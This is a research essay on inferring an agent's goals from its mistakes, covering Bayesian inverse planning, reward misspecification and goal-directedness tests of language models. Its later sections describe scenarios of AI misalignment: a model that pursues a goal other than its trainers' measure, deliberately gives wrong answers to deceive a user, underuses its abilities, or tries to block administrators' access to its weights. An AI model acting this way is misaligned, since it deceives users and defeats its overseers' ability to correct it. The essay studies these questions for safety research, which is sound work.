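Armstrong and Mindermann's result still allows an observer to infer goals from mistakes, provided that the observer assumes something about how the agent errs. The usual method applies Bayes' rule to goals, beliefs and planning limits together:

P(goal, beliefs, limits | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, beliefs, limits) × P(goal, beliefs, limits)

The last factor is the prior, which is how likely each combination of goal, beliefs and limits seemed before the agent acted. The factor before it comes from the error model, which specifies how likely an agent with that combination is to act this way. The observer multiplies the two factors for each combination, then divides by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

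### A detour with four explanations

Suppose a walker goes to the door of the near café, finds it closed, and continues to the far café. Going straight to the far café would have been quicker. An observer might reason as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this detour | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, knows the near café is closed, plans well | 70% | 5% | 0.035 | 21.9% |
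| Wants coffee, believes the near café is open | 10% | 80% | 0.080 | 50.0% |
| Wants a long walk | 10% | 25% | 0.025 | 15.6% |
| Wants coffee, knows the near café is closed, sets off without thinking | 10% | 20% | 0.020 | 12.5% |

The detour makes the false belief five times as likely as before, but the different goal only about one and a half times as likely, because a walker who wants exercise has many long routes to choose from and few of them stop at that door. The probability that the walker wants coffee falls only from 90% to 84%.

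An observer who ignored false beliefs and poor planning would have only the first and third explanations left. The probability that the walker wanted a long walk would then rise from 12.5% to 42%, because the observer would have no other good way to explain the detour. If the observer had often seen this walker out for exercise, and so gave the first and third explanations prior probabilities of 40% each, wanting a long walk would be more probable than a false belief, at 45% to 36%.

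### Temptation on the way to a café

Evans and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation. Their agents can have false beliefs and also preferences that are inconsistent over time, which the model represents with hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On the 30th day, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

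A "Naive" agent does not foresee such changes of mind, while a "Sophisticated" one does. In the paper's grid of streets, Alice is Naive. She sets out for the Vegetarian Cafe, comes to a donut store on the way and goes in. This is a mistake whichever food she prefers, since another branch of the same donut chain was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

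An observer who assumes that Alice is Naive can infer from her trip to the donut store that she prefers the café, and roughly by how much. In an invented example, a donut is worth 6 to her and a vegetarian meal 10. The nearest donut store is 4 minutes from her starting point, the one on her route to the café is 5 minutes away, and the café is 7. With k equal to 1 and each step a minute, the café is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her at the start and the nearest donut store 6/5 = 1.2, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the second store, a donut is worth the full 6 and the café, two minutes further on, only 10/3 = 3.3, so she stops for a donut. With the other numbers fixed, she would do this only if the meal were worth between 9.6 and 18. If it were worth less, she would go straight to the nearest donut store, and if it were worth more, she would walk past the second store to the café.

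Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason this way too. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had chosen the Vegetarian Cafe before. They rated explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation (for Alice) or avoiding it (for Beth) above the others, such as wanting variety or a long walk.

In the second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. Some suggested that Alice did not know about the nearer donut store, or that Beth was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. The three most likely types of explanation for each route were the same for the model and the participants. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, which explains the routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

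In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose the donut store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. The model, which allows for time inconsistency, gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the café as noise. The participants' majority is weak evidence because the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so an even split is within range.

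These experiments also measure agreement with human judgement rather than with the truth. People may share a mistaken assumption about how others err, and a model that copies their judgements would copy the mistake. Evans and colleagues called finding another standard a priority for later work.

### Agents that plan a few steps and replan

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) attributes an agent's mistakes to its planning. The agent searches for a plan within a randomly drawn limit on how many situations it can consider, then follows the partial plan towards the most promising situation it found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, the agent draws a new limit and plans again. It acts sensibly over short stretches but can still end up in a dead end.

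The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, runs this agent model in reverse:

1. Draw a set of guesses about the agent's goal, each with an empty plan and the same weight.
2. When the agent moves, extend each guess by simulating its next step. Compute more of the plan only if the existing plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
3. Multiply each guess's weight by the probability of the new observation under that guess.
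4. If a few guesses have most of the weight, copy the good ones and drop the bad ones. Then try some changes, such as a goal close to where the agent now is, or a new plan from the point where the guess and the observed path diverged.
5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its probability.

The algorithm saves computation because the observer never has to plan further ahead than the imagined agent does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with a method that works out the best action in every situation for every possible goal before watching the agent, and that treats mistakes as noise in the agent's choices.

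Both methods were tested on four tasks. In the first, a taxi delivers a passenger. The second is the puzzle with locked doors and single-use keys, in which the agent wants one of three gems. In the third, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and in the fourth, an attacker breaks into servers for one of 20 purposes. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given half of the agent's path.

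| Task | Possible goals | Replanning model | Noisy choice | Noisy choice with the path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 56% | 42% | 44% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 60% |
| Block words | 5 | 84% | 49% | 80% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The noisy-choice method did no better than guessing on the gems and intrusion tasks, mainly because it often could not finish working out the best actions. The last column is a better test of the two error models. It shows a version of the noisy-choice method that could concentrate its computation on situations along the agent's future path, which no real observer could do. After three quarters of the path, this version was ahead on all four tasks. The replanning model also had an advantage because it generated the imperfect paths. On paths that five people produced, the replanning model still ranked the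 true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the block words, after three quarters of the path.

The error models differ most when an agent turns back. In one maze, an agent picks up a key, then goes back for a second one that it needs for the blue gem. At that point, the blue gem becomes the most likely goal both in people's judgements and under the replanning model. The noisy-choice model still favours the yellow gem because it gives a fairly high probability to undoing an earlier step by accident. Across ten paths, the judgements of eight people correlated at 0.89 with the replanning model and 0.51 with the noisy-choice model.

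Alanqary and colleagues repeated the comparison with more people. Their full model of mistakes had a correlation with people's judgements of 0.87 on the gems task (18 people) and 0.86 on the block words (27 people). When an agent wasted its only key on the way to the red gem, people recognised its goal as soon as it opened the first door. At the same moment, the noisy-choice model shifted probability from the red gem to the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach. When an agent spelled "paer" for "pear", the noisy-choice model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves from there.

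The noisy-choice model did slightly better than the full model when the agent took only a few false steps in the maze, and it also did well on planning mistakes in the block task that took one or two moves to undo. An observer can treat small mistakes as noise, but has to explain a long detour or a permanent failure by how the agent plans.

### Tests that separate the limits

Past behaviour often fits several explanations. An observer who can intervene can also change one thing at a time and check whether behaviour shifts as it should if the agent has the supposed goal. The café example shows which explanations each change can tell apart. As before, coffee is worth 10, the near café is 3 minutes away and the far one 6. The table adds a mild coffee drinker, for whom coffee is worth 5.5. The mild drinker and the short-sighted walker both know that the near café is closed, and both stay at home.

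| Walker | Told whether the near café is open today | Given time to plan further ahead | Far café moves to 5 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed (goes to the near café) | Switches to the far café if the near one is closed | No change | No change |
| Unsure (goes to the far café) | Switches to the near café if it is open | No change | No change |
| Short-sighted (stays at home) | No change | Goes to the far café | Goes to the far café |
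| Mild coffee drinker (stays at home) | No change | No change | Goes to the far café |

Supplying the missing information separates mistakes caused by inaccurate beliefs or limited knowledge from those caused by imperfect reasoning. To tell the first two apart, the observer can let the walker check before setting out. The unsure walker expects a utility of 4 without checking. If it checks, it gets 7 on half the days and 4 on the others, an average of 5.5, so checking raises its expected utility by 1.5. The misinformed walker expects 6 without checking. It believes that if it checks, it will get 7 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise, an average of 6.7, so it expects to gain only 0.7. If phoning the café to check lowers utility by 1, the unsure walker will call and the misinformed one will not.

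A good decision can look like a poor one when the observer lacks information that the decision-maker had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of healthcare, where records may omit something the clinician could see. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, the observer should consider whether the records are incomplete before concluding that the clinician made a mistake.

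Allowing more time to think tests for imperfect reasoning alone, because extra thought does not reveal whether a café is open. It is also the only test in the table that distinguishes the short-sighted walker from the mild coffee drinker. Moving the café closer gets both of them out of the house. Better coffee at the far café would also distinguish them. If its value doubled for both, the mild drinker would go, for a gain of 5, but the short-sighted walker would stay at home because no 5-minute plan reaches the café.

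An observer can test for a goal by changing the route needed to reach it. Suppose a walker goes every morning to the far café, which is next door to a newsagent. If the café moves to another street at the same distance, a walker who wants coffee will follow it, while one who wants a newspaper will keep going to the newsagent. The test doesn't isolate any of the three limits, and it works only if the walker knows about the move and can plan far enough ahead to make the new trip, so the observer should check both conditions first.

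A proof in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, gives some support for watching an agent under different conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites the proof, which shows that if the agent's environments differ enough in how actions lead to results, the inferred reward will carry over to a new environment, even if the observer hasn't identified the reward completely. But this assumes that the observer has the right error model and that the agent stays the same throughout. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that allowed for human error treated people's behaviour as fixed over time. An agent that learns from one test may respond differently to the next for that reason alone.

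### When the error model is wrong

Suppose an observer assumes that the short-sighted walker chooses noisily, with a temperature of 1. A noisy walker would stay at home on 1.8% of days if coffee were worth 10, and on 94% of days if it were worth 2. Each day at home therefore favours the lower value by 52 to 1, and two days favour it by about 2,700 to 1, so the observer becomes more confident in the wrong value as days at home accumulate.

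*Human irrationality* (2021) found the same kind of error in simulations. In one, a short-sighted agent could see only a small reward nearby and went for it. An observer who assumed noisy choice concluded that this reward was not much smaller than a distant one that the agent had never considered. The accuracy of the inference depended much more on whether the observer had the right model of the agent's errors than on which kind of irrationality the agent had. An observer who knows that an agent is short-sighted can therefore find it quite easy to understand.

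Standard methods for inferring a driver's goals assume that the driver notices everything, so they can mistake limited attention for a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tested how well these methods could imitate a driver with limited attention if the inferred goals could include a bonus for driving over patches of ice. With that bonus, a driver who failed to notice the ice appears to enjoy driving over it.

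Some errors in the model are harmless. Suppose the misinformed walker chooses at a temperature of 2 and an observer assumes a temperature of 1. If the walker expects 2 units more from the near café than from the far one, the observer will infer a difference of only 1 but still rank the cafés correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong level of randomness only rescales the reward.

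Other small errors can ruin the inference. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider agents that discount rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay. They prove that if the observer has this factor even slightly wrong, the inferred reward may be almost unrelated to the true one as a guide to action.

Suppose a square on a grid gives an agent a reward of 900 on entry and a penalty of 1,000 when it leaves one step later. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether its reward function includes them. For an agent with a factor of 0.91, they add up to −10. If both were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel at 0.9 but add up to −10,000 at 0.91. A reward function that fits the behaviour at 0.9 can therefore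 contain a huge term that has no effect there but outweighs the other rewards at 0.91. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for an observer who is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. For example, someone who doesn't know that the near café has closed may conclude that a walker who passes it dislikes its coffee, when it is the walker's favourite. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error, which Skalse and Abate report can be catastrophic in some cases.

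Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also show that a tiny error in the model can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the reward, but their example changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. They then prove a limit on the error that holds under some extra assumptions:

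expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between assumed and actual behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions depends on the reward. The main assumption is roughly that once an action becomes less appealing as some reward rises, it cannot become more appealing as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails, but it held for many natural biases in their experiments. For agents that discount the future too steeply, the limit grows in proportion to the observer's error about the discount factor.

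In the first experiments, simulated agents moved around a grid with a distant goal, a smaller reward on the way, and lava. The agents slipped 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to future rewards. Small errors in the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and the error shrank as the assumed behaviour came closer to how the players actually behaved.

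The two papers disagree mainly about which reward functions an observer may rule out in advance. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, and in their experiments the observer has to infer a single number, such as the value of the goal, which excludes rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, and they accept that a narrower set might avoid some of their results, as long as it still contains the true reward. An observer can be fairly sure of this in a maze or a game, but nobody knows how to choose such a set for human values or the goals of an unfamiliar AI system. The Lunar Lander experiment also improved the observer's model by mixing in the players' recorded behaviour, so it does not show that researchers can find a good model of human error without such data.

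### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions an observer can rule out when an AI's environment changes. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility, that the observer can measure that utility, and that the AI has accurate beliefs about what its decisions lead to in the environment where the observer has watched it.

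In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and tries to help as many patients as possible recover. Among the patients it has seen, 40% have a certain level of blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. The AI must then treat people who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

The data do not show how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. With treatment 1, 40% of all patients are certain to recover and the other 60% might, so the recovery rate is between 40% and 100%. With treatment 0, 20% are certain to recover and 20% are certain not to, so the rate is between 20% and 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 is therefore between −40 percentage points (40 − 80) and 80 percentage points (100 − 20). Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all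 the data. In one, 80% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In the other, 40% recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. The AI could believe either model, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The observer can predict the AI's choice better if the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose 90% of the earlier patients already had that level of blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them. Treatment 1 would then succeed in at least 90% of cases and treatment 0 in at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

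A bounded agent is harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues model one kind as reliably rejecting an option only if another is better by more than some margin. When the observer was sure the AI would choose treatment 1, the guaranteed advantage was 0.35, so an AI with a margin of 0.4 might still choose treatment 0. If the AI's beliefs about its familiar environment are slightly inaccurate, the possible advantage of treatment 1 in the original example ranges from about −0.55 to 0.88, instead of from −0.4 to 0.8.

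Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a different goal from the one its trainers measure. Suppose that when a patient recovers by the trainers' measure, the AI counts this as a success at least 90% of the time. The observer can then conclude only that the advantage of treatment 1, by the AI's own standard, is between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two goals are related, the advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1, no matter how long they watch the AI.

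## Whether language models fail from inability or from not pursuing the goal

When a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Someone who sees only the result can't tell which. Measures based only on performance give the model a lower score in both cases, which is why the short-sighted walker scored near zero for a goal that it has by assumption. The difference affects how soon a model could improve. A model with an unused ability could do better as soon as a new prompt or some further training makes it try, but one that lacks the ability has to acquire it first.

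### Measuring the abilities first

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

Each score is an average over many attempts. The random score is what an agent would get by choosing its actions at random, and the full-use score is what the model would get if it used all its relevant abilities. A result of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A result above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

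Nobody can observe the full-use score directly, so Everitt and colleagues predict it. They choose tasks that break down into subtasks, test the model on each subtask alone, and simulate an agent that does equally well on every subtask within the larger task. For the short-sighted walker, this method would first establish that it plans only five minutes ahead. A coffee lover with that limit would stay at home, so staying at home is no evidence that the walker lacks the goal. (It is no evidence that the walker has the goal either.)

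The tests use a simulated table with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements | Estimating a block's height |
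| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers too, despite random slips and distracting passages from Wikipedia | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

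To predict the full-use score for the first task, the researchers take the blocks' true heights and add an error to each, drawn from the model's record of errors in estimating heights. They then pick the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights, note the true height of the tower those blocks make, and repeat this 10,000 times.

Suppose there are four blocks, of 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two-block tower is 17 cm. One model estimates heights well enough that its towers should average 16.8 cm, but they average 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random picking when it should gain 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Another model estimates heights less well and should average only 16.2 cm. It does average that, so it scores 1. Both models' towers are equally tall on average, but only the first model builds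 shorter towers than its ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering and combined tasks, although the researchers were not certain that the two closest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell short. Several models used their full abilities on the cognitive-effort task.

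Much of the shortfall came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. At least three of these readings were too high, since no block was taller than 10 cm. The typical error for tall blocks was nearly 1 cm, so the 0.12 cm gap between the third and fourth readings is very weak evidence of which block is taller. Averaging 25 readings of each block would have reduced the error to about 0.2 cm. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it didn't, and it built a worse arrangement than it could have. In a run of the information-gathering task, the same model measured each of the two leading blocks four times and built the tallest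 possible tower.

Goal-directedness also did not match performance in the plan-and-execute task. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers as well within the larger task as in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others in the larger task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

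One rival explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did not in some conditions. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but they stayed well below the predicted height.

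The method assumes that a model shows its full ability on the subtasks. If the first model in the example also held back when estimating single blocks, its true full-use score would be higher than 16.8 cm and its goal-directedness lower than 0.67. The method also assumes that the model understands how the subtasks fit together. Otherwise, poor planning would look like lack of effort. The logs mostly support this second assumption, although all the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

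A low score also reflects only how the model pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 25 times. A model that stops after one measurement may therefore be pursuing those goals as well as the one in the prompt.

These results come from models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how newer ones would score. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

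### A model's map of a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a later model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, by comparing its moves with its internal representation of its surroundings. The model receives a text map of a square grid that shows the walls, its own position and the goal, and chooses one step at a time. On the smallest grids (7 by 7), 97% of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest (15 by 15). The share was 100% in grids without inner walls and 67% in mazes.

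The researchers showed the model the whole grid because they could not interpret its behaviour when part of the grid was hidden. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more powerful model, doubled back needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning covered the next step and hardly ever its earlier moves. The researchers suspected a lack of relevant training, but they could not easily tell whether the model was unable to reach the goal or was not pursuing it.

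They then altered the grids without making them harder, by mirroring them, rotating them, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected the model's success or accuracy. Arghal and colleagues conclude that features relevant to the task drive its behaviour. However, the comparison could miss some habits. A tendency to drift right, for example, would help in about as many random grids as it hurt, whether or not the grids were mirrored.

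Another change did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Inability does not easily explain these detours, because the model always succeeded at the harder version. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

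To find out how the model represents the grid, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Using activations from just before the model began to reason, the probe classified each square as wall, open space, agent or goal. It was right for about 70% of squares. In the decoded maps, the agent and the goal were less than two squares from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but the walls were much less clear. The model's moves could not have revealed this difference, because an error about the goal's position and an error about a wall can lead to the same wrong turn.

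Other probes were used to look for plans. A probe on activations from before the reasoning predicted the first five moves 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. After the reasoning, probes predicted the next move more accurately (66%, up from 42%) but decoded the map less accurately.

If the model steers by a blurred map, some of its wrong moves should be correct on that map. Arghal and colleagues computed the shortest paths on each decoded map and found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The share was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in full mazes. On this reading, the model often resembles the misinformed walker, who wants coffee but heads for the wrong door because of a false belief.

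This reading calls for caution because two of the four directions are often equally good, so some wrong moves will fit a mistaken map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded maps, at about 87% against 82.5%. They should fit the decoded maps better if those maps accurately copy what the model steers by. Arghal and colleagues attribute this result to reducing each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct.

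Another experiment tested whether the decoded information controls the model's choices, by replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once could. The map that a probe reads from one layer may therefore be a by-product of the computation that chooses the move. Mistaken maps plausibly cause many of the errors, but the experiments do not establish this.

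### Missing cheese and the observer's categories

Both of these studies assume that researchers can say what the goal is and measure how far an agent pursues it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* rejects this assumption. It mainly criticises the maximum-entropy measure of MacDermott and colleagues, which scores an agent by how much an assumed goal helps an observer predict the agent's behaviour.

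The objection starts with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, so wandering at random is as good as the best strategy. The paper concludes that, without a qualification to the definition, an agent counts as pursuing anything it cannot influence.

The measure itself does not have this consequence. For a single choice, it is

score = average log probability of the agent's choice, assuming the goal − average log probability, guessing at random

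and the observer picks the noise level that makes the score highest. If there is no cheese, left and right are equally good, so a noisy cheese-seeker would choose each half of the time at any noise level. The score is log ½ − log ½ = 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect.

The paper mentions this proof in a footnote and replies that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in such a grid, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is correct, but it is a different complaint from the original one, because the mouse no longer counts as pursuing the cheese and the observer has learned nothing. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because they treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The formula of Everitt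 and colleagues is undefined here, since without cheese the full-use score equals the random score and the result is 0/0. The paper grants that their method could, in theory, handle such cases.

A variant of the example shows the stronger part of the objection. Suppose that a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If only the final outcome matters, both moves have the same utility and the score is zero. But if the observer treats falling in from the left as different from falling in from the right, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score of 0.69. The score changes because the observer describes the outcomes differently, even though the mouse behaves the same way.

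Ordinary goals raise the same difficulty. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate how hard it can be to separate such goals. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal in a small grid from one square to as many as four. An agent that pursued the larger goal perfectly always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its real reward did. They also prove that if the mouse's moves affect the cheese only through where the mouse ends up, the mouse scores at least as high on their measure for wanting to be in that place as for wanting the cheese.

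MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any agent that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, which is the same as Shah's utility function. They therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful.

Changing the environment can settle some of these questions, as with the tests that move a café. An experimenter could swap the cheese for cream cheese or put it in another grid. But the experimenter has to choose which differences to test, and there are always more that could be tested. The paper's safety example is a language model that might be trying to block administrators' access to its weights. An investigator has to decide what would count as trying before measuring whether the model is doing it.

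The paper also doubts that looking inside an agent can reveal its goal. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and a mouse could reliably find cheese while looking only for something yellow. In the paper's own experiment, up to 1,000 small networks each learned one of two tasks, and a classifier given only their weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is only weak evidence against the method of Arghal and colleagues, because they read the activations of a single network and controlled its inputs. They cite the paper, agree that behaviour alone is not enough, and describe their method as a complement to behavioural measures. The objection still applies, though, because their probes locate the goal square on the model's map but don't show that the model is trying to reach it.

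The two sides disagree less in practice than the paper's title suggests. The paper accepts that these measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them and apply them only in suitable settings. It recommends studying how agents behave in realistic simulations, which doesn't require deciding beforehand what their goals are.

### Unsure of beliefs and goals at once

People attribute goals to animals with some success, despite similar ambiguities. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is harder with language models. An observer who knows two of the three things that matter, an agent's beliefs, its desires and its actions, can often work out the third. Animals' desires are roughly known, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry dog walks past a bowl of meat, it probably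 hasn't noticed the meat.

An observer is often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. A model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one, or may not want to give it, and it has no equivalent of hunger to make either explanation more likely. Training rewards a model for reducing its prediction errors, but the model need not pursue this, just as animals selected for reproductive fitness do not think about it.

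Smith and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about a virus. According to the prompt, a correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon, a wrong one will make the project fail, and the model must reply with a single letter. A model that answers wrongly here but gets the same question right without the threat isn't failing out of ignorance, and may be trying to deceive the user. Google's Gemma 3 27B, however, often gave a wrong letter and then added that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was refusing to help while also trying to follow the instruction to give one letter. They admit that it might instead have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to hold back the disclaimer, which would again be a failure of ability.

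Experiments that change a belief and observe the result are also less reliable with language models, because a prompt that supplies a fact can lead the model to play a role. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim, and they infer that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. When a prompt cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, it replied as if writing a scene from a novel, even describing its posture. With prompts like the Secret Service one, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always brought it back to its usual identity. An experimenter who tells a model that the near café is closed may therefore change what it believes or only prompt it to roleplay.

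A model that only talks also cannot reveal its beliefs through its actions, as people and animals can when they act against a belief they profess or signal. If a chatbot's statements contradict each other, it is not obvious which one reflects what it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that use tools and take actions, although they warn that more realistic behaviour also allows more explanations. In the blocks task, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure each block several times, then built its towers without doing so. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the record does not show whether the model preferred to finish quickly or just failed to follow its own advice.

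## Whether more capable models fail consistently or at random

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure the blocks several times, then did not. An observer cannot tell why from a single run, but repeating the task gives more evidence. A model that fails the same way every time may be pursuing some other goal, while a single goal is unlikely to explain errors that differ from run to run. Researchers disagree about which pattern will become more common as models improve.

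### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. This claim, which he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence, is roughly the opposite of Yudkowsky's prediction that powerful agents will look coherent. He uses "coherence" to mean how well a single, consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour, which is looser than the decision-theoretic sense.

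In his view, the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes that a superintelligent system will pursue only one well-defined goal. Humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, have changing and conflicting aims and often sabotage themselves. He almost never sees a clear rival goal behind language models' misbehaviour, which is ill-conceived and changes with small details of the prompt or with the random seed. Pursuing only one goal also severely constrains a system, and he expects this constraint to become harder to meet as the system becomes more complex.

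If Sohl-Dickstein is right, the failures of advanced AI will resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. He and his colleagues later gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. He also expects such failures to surprise people less, because an incoherent system blunders at every stage of its development, whereas a coherent one with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the error in its goal mattered.

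He tested the theory by surveying 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters did not know the hypothesis, and each received the list in a random order. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent by one group tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other.

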